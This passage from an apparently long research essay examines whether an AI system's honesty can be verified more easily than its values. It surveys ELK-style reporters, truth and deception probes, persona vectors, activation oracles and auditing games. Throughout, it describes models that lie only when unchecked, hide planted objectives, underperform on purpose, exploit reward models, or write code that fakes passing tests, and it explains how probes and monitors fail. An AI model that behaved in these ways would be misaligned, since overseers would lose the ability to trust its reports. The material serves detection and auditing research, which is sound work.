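Theorem 5.2 shows only that training *may* produce an evaluation simulator, not how likely this is. It applies to training that depends only on the agent's behavior and is "indifferent" between agents that perform perfectly. The paper calls a training method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it might produce either one. The assumption of indifference therefore contains much of the conclusion. If developers had good reason to think that their training favored honest agents, the training would not be indifferent in this sense, and the theorem would not apply.

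Training might favor an honest reporter because neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, according to earlier research summarized in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026). An honest reporter only has to locate the predictor's information about the diamond, while a human simulator has to model how people reason, which seems more complicated. Christiano and colleagues consider strengthening the tendency toward simplicity by penalizing complex reporters.

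They object that a model of human reasoning has a fixed size, while translation gets harder as the predictor grows. If the predictor represents the vault as a collection of atoms, an honest reporter has to work out which atoms make up the diamond, and at some point that could be more complicated than imitating a person. They concede that the example isn't realistic, but think other mismatches between human concepts and an AI's could have the same effect.

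Christiano and colleagues have more hope for penalizing computation. The predictor has already computed what happened in the vault, and an honest reporter can reuse that work, whereas a human simulator has to go through a person's reasoning for each question. The penalty could fail if imitating that reasoning takes little computation in the training scenes. They leave open whether someone could build a set of training scenes where it takes more.

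Developers could also test a reporter by replacing its predictor with a different one. An honest reporter depends on how one particular predictor stores information, so its answers should turn into gibberish. A human simulator needs only the video, so it would still give sensible answers. Astral Codex Ten compares this to testing a suspect translator of Chinese with a recording in Klingon, which an honest translator wouldn't understand. But a dishonest reporter could memorize what its own predictor looks like and produce nonsense whenever it is connected to a different one. Other researchers skip the reporter and try to read what a network represents directly from its activations.

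Developers could also show the system two nearly identical scenes, one with obvious tampering and one with the same tampering hidden, a proposal similar to the consistency checks in the previous section. A human simulator would report the tampering only when it is obvious. But a dishonest reporter might also learn to keep its stories consistent across scenes.

These objections show that the methods come without a guarantee, which is a problem for certifying honesty, but they don't show that the methods would usually fail. Christiano and colleagues treat the research as a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" tries to describe a case where it fails. One plausible case is enough to defeat the method, however unlikely it is. They chose this strict standard because they fear a method that works on human-level AI may fail soon afterwards, before anyone has time to replace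 it.

### One false answer with two explanations

Behavior is also poor evidence of honesty because a false answer can come from a false belief or from a bad goal. Suppose the coding assistant assigns probability b to all the tests passing. It values an accurate report at 1 and pleasing the programmer at w, and a report of success always pleases her. Reporting success then has an expected value of b + w, and reporting failure has an expected value of 1 − b, so the assistant reports success whenever 2b + w > 1, which can happen because b is high or because w is high.

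| Explanation of the report | b | w | Value of "pass" | Value of "fail" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Lie | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

In both cases the assistant says that the tests pass, and the programmer learns only that 2b + w is more than 1.

She could run the conversation again and tell the assistant that a hospital depends on the code, hoping that this doubles the value it places on accuracy. The mistaken assistant would still report success, which is worth 1.8 to it, against 0.2 for reporting failure. The lying assistant would now report failure, which is worth 1.8, against 1.2 for reporting success. But a switch would not prove that the assistant had lied, because the new prompt might make an honest assistant read the log again, as with the reruns in section 2. If b then fell from 0.9 to 0.1, the honest assistant would switch its answer too. To tell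 these cases apart, the programmer has to know or assume something about how high stakes affect the assistant's reading.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that an observer who knew exactly what a person would do in every situation still could not deduce what she wanted. They divide a person into a reward function, which gives the value she places on each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behavior. The planner includes her biases and limitations, which can show up as false beliefs. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function.

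Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the simplest explanation of a person's behavior may not be the right one, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One is that she wants nothing and merely acts as she does, and another is that she wants to do exactly what she does at every moment. Each is barely more complex than a description of the behavior itself. Any sensible explanation also has a rival of about the same complexity, in which the person has the opposite goals and is systematically bad at pursuing them. For example, an assistant that successfully deceives the programmer would behave just like one that tries to inform her but makes exactly the errors that mislead her in the same way. The argument is partly informal, because it measures simplicity by the length of a computer program and depends on choosing a "reasonable" programming language.

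Solving this problem requires an assumption about how the agent plans, which can't come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about who is being irrational, which implies that they share such assumptions about each other. Lord Herschell could rely on these shared assumptions when he judged the tramway directors, but an auditor can't assume that they hold for an AI.

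Smith and colleagues discuss a practical example of this problem. Other researchers trained a model to summarize loan applications, which another copy of the model then approved or rejected. The training rewarded favoring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalized any summary that mentioned nationality openly. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavored countries more critically, which the monitor missed. It may have planned to hide what it was doing, or it may simply have picked up a habit of writing more harshly about some applicants. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely because the training was so narrow, but they say more investigation is needed.

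In one respect, honesty is harder to verify than good conduct. Suppose an auditor had a complete record of what the coding assistant would do in every possible situation. She would know whether it would ever do anything harmful, without needing to know its goals. She would also know every false statement it would ever make, but she might still not know which were lies, because that depends on what the assistant believes.

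Real auditors see only a small part of that record and have to predict the rest. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive bounds on what an agent will do in new environments, assuming that an internal model of the world guides its behavior. These bounds limit, in theory, how well anyone can predict such an agent from its past behavior alone, and they apply to its actions as much as to its answers.

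### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a tester puts the coding assistant through 3,000 trials and finds no lies. If it lies at a rate p and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^3000, which is 5% when p is about 0.001. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the assistant lies less than about 0.1% of the time under these conditions. With no lies found, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so she would need about 3 million trials to lower it to one in a million. An assistant that lied just under 0.1% of the time and wrote a million reports a day would tell almost 1,000 lies daily.

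This assumes that the tester recognizes every lie. If she catches only 60% of them, the same clean record supports an upper limit of about 0.17% on the rate of lying.

The same arithmetic applies to harmful acts. If the assistant could have deleted a customer's data in 3,000 trials and never did, its rate of deletion is below about 0.1% in situations like those. Honesty tests are easier to run, because asking a question takes less work than building a realistic system with data to delete. This advantage shrinks for the most worrying lies, the ones the assistant has a reason to tell, because the tester must also build a situation that gives it a reason.

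The 0.1% limit applies only to conditions like those in the trials. Suppose the assistant lies only in a type of situation that comes up in one in 100,000 conversations. A random sample of 3,000 conversations has about a 3% chance of including one. The tester can create the situation deliberately, but she may not think of it.

Repeated trials are much weaker evidence of honesty if the system can tell a test from real use. Engineers can trust a load test because a bridge doesn't behave better when people are watching, but a capable AI might. Suppose developers retrain the assistant after catching it in false reports, and the number they catch falls from 50 a week to 5. The assistant may now lie less, or it may lie more skillfully or only in reports it expects nobody to check. The developers can't find out which by running more tests of the same type.

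People also cannot safely test for a treacherous turn, because the system would behave well as long as they could correct it or shut it down. This problem applies equally to honesty and values.

### Whether honesty carries over to harder questions

Researchers need experiments to find out how often training produces an honest reporter. Because they can't score results on questions that nobody can answer, they use as stand-ins questions whose answers they know but leave out of training.

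In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 quirky models that gave wrong answers on cue. Each model learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic error when "Bob" appeared, such as accepting a sum whose first digit was one too high. The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's activations, on the easiest quarter of the questions with "Alice" in the prompt. They tested the probes on the hardest quarter with "Bob" in the prompt, where the model's own answers were unreliable.

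The best kind of probe recovered 75% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful performance. The average AUROC was 0.53 for untruthful performance and 0.87 for truthful performance, so the probe scored a little under 0.8. When the researchers didn't separate easy from hard questions, the best probe recovered 89% of the gap. The same kind of probe recovered between 40% and 92% depending on the subject, excluding two sets of questions where the gap was too small for a reliable comparison.

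A pattern learned from a network's internal activity on easy questions mostly held on harder ones, even when the model gave wrong answers. This is encouraging for researchers who study what happens inside networks, but the experiment did not test whether a model's own answers become honest. The models had been trained to give wrong answers in response to a particular name, so their training gave them no incentive to hide what they knew.

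Harris and colleagues describe earlier experiments that are closer to Theorem 5.1 because the evaluator makes mistakes. In these, a strong model learned from a weaker model's answers, errors included. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would be an evaluation simulator. The students avoided some of their teachers' errors but not all of them, so real training doesn't always produce the perfect imitator the theorem describes. Harris and colleagues expect the errors that survive to be the systematic ones. For example, agreeing with the user is a simple rule that earns a lot of reward, so a preference for simple rules can favor flattery over honesty.

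Harris and colleagues tried to work with a model's tendency to say what its evaluator will accept. Their idea is to tell the model during training how reliable its evaluator is, and then tell it in use that the evaluator is very reliable. The model should then at least give answers suited to an evaluator who accepts only the truth.

One experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with seven billion parameters, to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, and approving it earned s points, where s measured how easily the evaluator was swayed. In training s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, so the model earned more by approving wrong answers when s was above 1. Each prompt included a label describing the evaluator's suggestibility. After training, the researchers used a label of 0%, which meant an evaluator stricter than any in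 training.

Models trained without labels approved 47.9% of wrong sums, and models trained with randomly shuffled labels approved 47.6%. With correct labels, this false-positive rate averaged 21.6%, and accuracy rose from 51.5% without labels to 73.8%. The results varied widely between runs. Harris and colleagues trained the model nine times with correct labels, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the computer's random choices. In six runs the model learned to adjust its answers to the label, and in three it went on approving wrong sums much as the original model had. The developers could not have known beforehand which seeds would work, and they could tell the runs apart afterwards only because anyone can check a one-digit sum.

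## Reading beliefs and goals from a network's activations

An auditor who can't rely on a model's answers can instead examine its activations, the numbers it computes while producing them. Suppose the coding assistant has read a log that lists three failures and is about to report that every test passed. Its activations may contain a trace of those failures, and perhaps also of whatever is leading it to hide them. If the auditor could read both, she would know that the report was a lie and why the assistant told it. If beliefs were much easier to read than goals, that would strongly support the view that honesty is easier to verify than values.

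In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers treats reading beliefs and reading goals as parts of one project. He proposes to explain AI systems as people explain each other, by their attitudes to propositions, which are what sentences express. A coding assistant might believe that the tests pass, want them to pass, or want the programmer to think they pass. Chalmers's central challenge to researchers is "thought logging", a running record of a system's relevant attitudes. That requires finding out which propositions a network represents and which attitude it takes to each. A network that represents "the tests pass" may believe it, want it, or merely be processing a sentence that mentions it.

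### How a linear probe works

Researchers usually read beliefs with a linear probe. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false. They ran 1,594 of these through Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta. The model processes text in 32 successive stages, called layers, and each layer produces 4,096 numbers for every token. They recorded the numbers at the final full stop, because by then the model has processed the whole sentence. For each layer, this gave a list of 4,096 numbers per sentence, labelled 1 if the sentence was true and 0 if it was false.

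The probe is another list of 4,096 numbers, called weights. To classify a sentence, it subtracts the average activations of the training sentences, multiplies each result by its weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability:

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the sentence's activations, μ is the average and w is the weights. Suppose a toy network has only two activations, with weights 2 and −1. A sentence whose activations are 1.5 and 0.5 above average scores 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 2.5, which converts to a 0.92 probability of being true. A sentence with −1 and 1 scores −3, which converts to 0.05. Training adjusts the weights until true sentences score high and false ones score low. Poulis and colleagues trained on 1,116 sentences and held out 478 for testing.

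Researchers often call w a "truth direction" because it points from the region of activations where false sentences tend to lie towards the region where true ones do. The probe uses only the activations, not the sentence itself, and doesn't change the model. It is very simple, so when it succeeds, the network's activations probably already separate most true sentences from false ones.

A probe can score highly without having found truth. In Llama, probes trained on the simple city sentences were nearly perfect from the fourth layer on. But between the fourth and tenth layers, these probes had an AUROC of about 0 on negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", meaning they almost always ranked false sentences above true ones. They may have learned whether the city and country go together, which makes a plain sentence true and a negated one false. In the middle layers,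 the probes handled both kinds of sentence.

### An early attempt to find truth without labels

A probe trained on human labels could learn what people think is true, like the human simulator in the vault problem. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* by using logical consistency instead of labels. A statement and its negation can't both be true, and few other things a network represents should follow that pattern.

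Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two texts, one that answers "yes" and one that answers "no". A probe gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalizes hedging, because a probe that gave 0.5 for everything would satisfy the first. A probe that gives 0.6 and 0.5 scores 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26, while one that gives 0.95 and 0.05 scores 0.0025. Neither term uses the right answer. The researchers also subtracted the average activations of all the "yes" texts from those of each "yes" text, and did the same for "no", so that the probe couldn't just detect which word the text ended with.

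Across ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own adjusted answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. When the researchers put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of a model called UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, because it tended to continue the pattern. The method's accuracy on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. It looked as though researchers could learn what a model knew regardless of what it said. However, the method sorts answers into two groups without indicating which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored it using whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, though they described a way to identify the true group without labels.

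In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the method on a larger model, LLaMA 30b, using plain sentences and their negations. The probes met the logical conditions almost perfectly but were right between 50% and 57% of the time, and 50% is the lowest score the assignment rule allows. Most of them had learned to detect the word "not". At one layer, the average output was 0.990 for plain sentences and 0.012 for negated ones, although only about half of each were true. A probe that always gives 1 to the plain sentence and 0 to its negation makes both terms of the training loss zero. Subtracting each group's average activation was supposed to prevent this but didn't.

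Better data preparation might fix that failure, but Levinstein and Herrmann think the approach has a deeper problem because many properties besides truth obey the same logic. For any sentence, the probability that it is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, is 1. So a probe that tracked "true and commonly believed" would pass every test of this kind. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly argues that even when subtracting the averages works, the next most prominent difference between the two texts may not be knowledge.

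Probes trained on labelled data did badly in the same study. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt a published probe, which correctly classified 81% to 83% of scientific facts but only 37% to 41% of their negations. Adding labelled negations on another subject raised accuracy on the negations to between 53% and 60%. Poulis and colleagues later trained simpler probes that, from the middle layers onward, did generalise to negated sentences, so failure on negations isn't inevitable, but it does show how easily a researcher can mistake something else for truth.

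### Four standards for calling a state a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein proposed conditions that an internal state should meet before anyone calls it a belief. Economists can find out what a person believes by offering bets, since someone who prefers a dollar if it rains to a dollar if it doesn't must think rain more likely. A language model can't collect a dollar and may not care about one. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for a state inside the network that does the job of a belief. Their four conditions come in degrees:

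- Accuracy: on questions where the model ought to know the answer, what researchers decode from the state is mostly right.
- Coherence: the state follows logic and survives rephrasing, so that a sentence and its negation get opposite verdicts.
- Uniformity: the same method of decoding works whatever the subject, from cities to job applicants.
- Use: the model relies on the state when it decides what to write.

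The accuracy condition resembles how a linguist begins with an unknown language. She starts with obvious things, such as whether it is raining, because she can assume the speakers are right about them and use that to work out what they mean. Similarly, researchers can test accuracy only on settled questions, which are seldom the ones they want to ask an AI about.

A probe trained on questions with known answers would work on other questions if the model represented truth the same way in both, but the evidence for this is weak. Poulis and colleagues tried sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on the lists of five. One trained directly on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the activations did contain the information, but along a different direction. Sums with two or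 three operations caused similar trouble. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact, the truth direction was almost at right angles to the one found without the question. They tested only models with two to nine billion parameters, and they can't rule out that the models encode truth in a more complicated way that a linear probe misses.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports that across fourteen small models, the more facts a model lacks, the less a single direction captures of what a full linear probe can find. Both results suggest that truth directions work best where the model recalls a fact. The coding assistant has to work out from a long log whether the tests passed, which is more like counting cities than remembering where Paris is.

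The condition of use separates beliefs from other information. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate it with an uncle who is always wrong about the stock market. Anyone could make good forecasts by reversing his tips, but the reversed tips wouldn't be his beliefs, because he buys shares according to the original ones. A probe could likewise be accurate by exploiting patterns that the model itself doesn't use.

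Researchers test whether a model uses an internal representation by changing its activations and watching what it does. For example, a model might have to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a wet day. Researchers could shift its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" along the direction that separates true statements from false ones, towards the false side. If the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably relying on that representation. Some results are encouraging. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) describes an earlier method that made models more truthful by shifting their activations along such directions. In the one-layer toy network of *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), a truth direction appeared during training, and the network used it to adjust its confidence about a second fact depending on whether the first had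 been true.

However, Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, found a direction that distinguished lies from honest answers very well but couldn't be used to turn one into the other. Adding it to honest answers produced gibberish instead of coherent lies in all eight attempts, and subtracting it from lies produced the truth in none of eight. This is a single-author preprint with very small samples, so it only suggests that a direction researchers can read may not be one the model uses.

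Herrmann and Levinstein point out that what a belief leads a system to do depends on what the system wants. More true beliefs help a model whether it aims to tell the truth or to deceive. In the umbrella example, researchers know what a good answer looks like because the prompt says that the person wants to stay dry. With an assistant that may be trying to mislead the programmer, they don't know which change in behavior would confirm that they had found its belief. Tests of use therefore work best when the goal is obvious, which it isn't when a model is lying.

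### Apollo Research's deception probe

A truth probe could serve as a lie detector by flagging statements that the model internally represents as false. But it would miss an answer like Samuel Bronston's, which was true but misleading. Berger's *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (2026) found that some openly available models reliably deceive with misleading statements that aren't false. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, instead looked for deception itself in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025).

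They trained a linear probe on pairs of texts that combined a simple factual statement with an instruction to be honest in one version and deceptive in the other. They cut off the end of each statement and used the activations at the last five remaining tokens, at a single layer. To judge a new response, they averaged the probe's scores across all its tokens. They set the alarm threshold so that about 1% of ordinary, harmless chat responses would exceed it.

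Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with false alarms on 1% of harmless ones. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, could reproduce this only by copying what appears to be a mistake in the published code. The code pooled the tokens of all the harmless responses and set the threshold at the score that 1% of tokens exceeded. The method as described averages the scores within each response first, then sets the threshold at the score that 1% of responses exceed. Long responses contribute more tokens to a pool, so the two thresholds can differ, and here the corrected one was stricter. With it, the share of lies caught in a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%. The original threshold must also have raised false alarms on more than 1% of harmless responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that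 the threshold was unstable and that small changes, such as using a different layer, could greatly alter how many lies the probe caught.

The share of alarms that are real depends on how common lies are. Suppose the coding assistant makes 100,000 statements and lies in one out of every 1,000. At the lower figure, the probe catches about 73 of the 100 lies. With a 1% false-alarm rate, it also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest statements. Of the 1,072 alarms, 73 are real, which is about 7%.

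| Lies per 1,000 statements | Lies caught | False alarms on honest statements | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 1% | 9% |
| 1 | 73.2% | 1% | 7% |
| 1 | 73.2% | 0.1% | 42% |
| 100 | 73.2% | 1% | 89% |

Restoring the original 96% would barely raise the 7%, whereas cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise it sixfold. Even at 7%, an auditor who read only the flagged statements would find 73 lies in about 1,000 instead of 100 in 100,000. But she couldn't treat a single alarm as proof, and she would miss 27 lies. The 1% false-alarm rate is for ordinary chat, and honest statements about deception or wrongdoing might set off the probe more often.

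It isn't clear what the Apollo probe detects. Its training labels record whether the researchers had told the model to be deceptive, so the probe may have learned to recognize a deceptive frame of mind, or just the traces of such an instruction. It could do either without detecting what the model believes about any particular fact. This could explain why the probe does much worse on models that learned during training to lie. It also puts the probe somewhere between a tool for reading beliefs and one for reading goals.

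*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by the deception team at the research organization FAR.AI, argues that a model can learn to answer "no" by reflex when asked whether it is misaligned. But a model that lies only when it won't get caught, or invents plausible excuses, probably has to keep track of the truth and of the fact that it is hiding it. If so, the lies that matter most should leave the clearest traces. This argument about what strategic lying requires is plausible, but the team concedes that a linear probe can read only what a network represents linearly and that researchers may pick out the wrong representation.

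### What researchers have read about goals

Work on goals started with much simpler systems. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Turner, Grietzer and colleagues studied a network that steered a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese had always been near the top right corner. When it was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, so the network seemed to pursue different goals in different mazes. They found eleven channels that tracked where the cheese was, each a group of activations laid out like a map of the maze. By editing these channels, they could partly control where the mouse went.

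The experiment alone is not enough to identify the mouse's goal. Someone who changes the map so that the mouse heads for the bottom left may have given it a new destination, or may have made it believe that the cheese is there. The mouse would behave the same way in both cases. Armstrong and Mindermann raised this problem about behavior, and it also applies to edits inside the network. Chalmers distinguishes a proposition from an attitude to it, such as belief or desire, and the edit doesn't establish which attitude changed.

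In language models, researchers have mostly found character traits. *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, describes an automated method that starts from the name and description of a trait, such as "evil" or "sycophancy" (telling people what they want to hear). The method writes instructions that encourage or discourage the trait, collects the model's responses, and subtracts the average activations of the responses without the trait from the average of those with it. The difference is a direction, much like a truth direction. Adding it to the activations of two small models made them show the trait. When further training made a model more sycophantic, its activations had usually shifted along the sycophancy direction, even though that direction came from instructions and not from the training.

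OpenAI researchers found something similar for a trait nobody had designed. Models that learn a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, sometimes begin to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues compared GPT-4o's activations before and after such training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The feature that most strongly controlled the malicious answers responded to text in the voice of morally dubious characters. The researchers could use it to predict whether a model would misbehave.

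These results are valuable to an auditor because they point to something inside the network that shifts before or along with bad behavior. But a trait isn't a goal that a system would pursue across situations. A programmer who knows that her coding assistant has drifted towards sycophancy has reason to check its cheerful reports, but she still doesn't know whether it would delete failing tests to get a better review, or whether it would stop if she might notice.

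### Asking another model what the activations mean

A newer method doesn't depend on choosing the concept in advance. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained language models to take activations as input and answer ordinary questions about them. An auditor could feed an oracle the coding assistant's activations and ask about both its beliefs and its goals, such as whether it thinks the tests passed and what it is trying to achieve. The oracles could recover information that a model had acquired in further training and that appeared nowhere in the text it was reading, including malign tendencies, although nobody had trained the oracles on such models. The best oracles matched or beat earlier methods on all four tasks in the study.

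An oracle also closely resembles the reporter in the vault problem and could fail in the same way. The activations carry much information about the text the assistant was reading, so an oracle could guess from the text what an assistant in that position would probably think, and usually be right. Its answers would then be wrong when the assistant believed something unexpected, which is when the auditor most needs them. Cooney and colleagues consider activation oracles a possible source of evidence about beliefs, but note that getting enough reliable and general evidence from such tools is hard in practice.

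### Are beliefs easier to find than goals?

Labelled examples are easier to get for beliefs than for goals. The probe that Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt came with 6,084 true and false statements on six subjects, and anyone can generate thousands of sums. No such collection exists of models with known goals, because researchers know a model's goals only when they have put them there. The FAR.AI team, for example, trained a model to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answered a physics question, and to deny doing so. Each such model takes work to build and supplies one example of a goal, though it can supply many examples of behavior.

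Labels for true and false statements give honesty research only a limited advantage, because they record what is true, not what the model believes. The two rarely differ on easy facts, but whether a statement is a lie depends on the model's belief, so researchers need models whose contrary beliefs they have already confirmed. Cooney and colleagues call this circular, since showing that a model believes the opposite of what it said is itself a kind of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test only models whose lies someone can already detect. For goals, researchers can easily produce labels by instructing the model, as Chen and colleagues did with traits. These labels have the same weakness as the Apollo probe's, because they record what the model was told to do.

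It is harder to say whether representations of beliefs or goals are more stable across contexts. Truth directions vary with the layer, the difficulty of the question and the wording of the prompt. Persona vectors carried over from instructions to further training, but only in small models and for a few traits, and the maze network's goals depended on the maze. Goals may also be inactive in some contexts. An assistant that would hide failures only when nobody was checking might show no trace of this in its activations while it fixed an ordinary bug under supervision.

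An auditor can test for a belief by entering a proposition, such as "Three tests fail", after the log and running a truth probe on it. She could try the same with goals by entering "I would hide a failing test if nobody checked". That would turn a question about values into a question about honesty, as people who think honesty is easier to verify hope to do. It works only if the model has accurate beliefs about its own goals. When Cooney and colleagues asked Meta's Llama-3.3-70B 22 yes/no questions about hidden objectives and similar matters, it wrongly answered yes to four, including whether it had a hidden objective. They also think someone could probably train a model to have harmful goals that it wasn't aware of enough to report, even if it were honest.

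Causal tests work slightly better for goals and traits than for beliefs. If adding a direction to a model's activations makes it flatter people, the test shows that the direction promotes flattery. Changing a belief has no fixed effect on behavior, because the effect depends on the model's goals. The advantage holds for traits that show directly in the text, but it mostly disappears for goals in the fuller sense. As the mouse and its cheese illustrate, what a goal leads a system to do depends on what the system believes.

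Nobody appears to have directly compared reading beliefs with reading goals. Most of the evidence about truth directions comes from small models, while the evidence about traits comes from other models and uses other measures of success. A fair comparison would use the same models, each concealing both a belief and a goal. One team would look for the beliefs and another for the goals, with the same number of examples and the same rate of false alarms. The comparison would also need a way to confirm the beliefs and goals without the tools under test. Until someone does this, the case that beliefs are easier to read rests mainly on the supply of sentences known to be true, which is greatest on subjects where nobody needs a probe.

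## Audits of models trained to hide an objective

To test whether people can find a model's goals, researchers can plant a goal in a model, train the model not to reveal it, and ask other people to investigate. They call this an auditing game. Because the researchers know the planted goal, they can tell whether the auditors found it, which nobody can do for an ordinary model.

### The 2025 auditing game

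Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ran the best-known auditing game in 2025. Their model's hidden goal was to please reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human judges. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, acquired this goal.

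The developers first trained the model on a large body of text that included documents about an invented Oxford study. According to the study, all reward models share 52 odd preferences. Some are harmless, such as a liking for recipes that include chocolate, and others are dangerous, such as a dislike of answers that tell people to see a doctor. The developers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide this. The resulting model put chocolate in every recipe, asked for tips and broke coding conventions. To win, auditors had to find the single motive behind these oddities.

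Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that four teams investigated the model without knowing what its developers had planted, and three found the goal. *Diff Mining* (2026), a paper on another auditing method, notes that not all teams succeeded even after tens of researcher-hours.

The game shows that people can find a planted goal that a model conceals, but not how often they would succeed. Three of the four teams won. If every team had the same chance of winning, the 95% confidence interval for that chance would run from about 19% to 99%. The teams can't narrow that range by playing again, because they now know the answer. The UK AI Security Institute ran a similar game in which its auditors could not reliably identify models trained to underperform deliberately.

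### Automated auditors

AI agents, language models that use tools and work through many steps on their own, can repeat the same audit any number of times from the same starting point. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its activations. It found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, often failing because it fixed on an early hypothesis. The success rate rose to 42% when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another program combine their findings.

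Running ten agents would produce at least one success about 75% of the time if each succeeds 13% of the time and the attempts are independent (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75). But someone would still have to pick out the correct report without knowing the answer. Anthropic also cautions that it used the game both to develop and to test the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

The agents relied on searching the training data and on sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the autoencoders helped only when researchers trained them on the same data as the model, including the documents about the invented study. The autoencoders may have worked mainly as an indirect way of finding those documents. An auditor who finds such a document learns why the model behaves as it does, but a goal that nobody planted might not come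 from any such document.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tried the game without the training data. Their tool, a natural language autoencoder, consists of two language models. One describes an activation in writing, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, so the descriptions must preserve information about the activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with this tool found the goal between 12% and 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools.

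In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, got one containing chocolate, and read descriptions of the activations behind the answer. Some descriptions mentioned "known reward model biases". To win under these rules, the agent had to show that the model knew its odd behavior exploited documented flaws in reward models. Auditors in this game therefore had to establish what the model believed to identify its goal.

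The tool has weaknesses. Its descriptions sometimes mention things that are not in the text. It began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had some knowledge of the invented study even though its own training data did not include the study. When the researchers trained a version on a later layer of the network, its descriptions mentioned specific quirks but not reward models. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and interprets the results cautiously.

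### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test, AuditBench, because a method that works on one model may not work on others. They planted 14 behaviors in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One copy flatters its users, another favors Russia's interests when discussing policy, and a third invents citations about AI safety. Another behaves much like the dishonest coding assistant. When it can't solve a programming problem, it writes code that returns the answers the tests expect and presents this as a complete solution. The researchers used two methods to plant each behavior and two to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

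The auditor is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, another of Anthropic's smaller models. The researchers instruct it to find the planted behavior. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens, then makes ten guesses. Another language model judges whether any guess matches the planted behavior. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools, for 896 attempts per set.

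| Tools the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any one of those three, without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools require no access to the model's activations. Text completion has the model continue raw text without the chat format. User sampling has it write the user's next message, which can reveal what kinds of conversations it saw in training. Prefilling makes it begin its answer with words the auditor chose. When one of these tools is used with a helper, a second model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts for it, runs them all and gives the agent the results.

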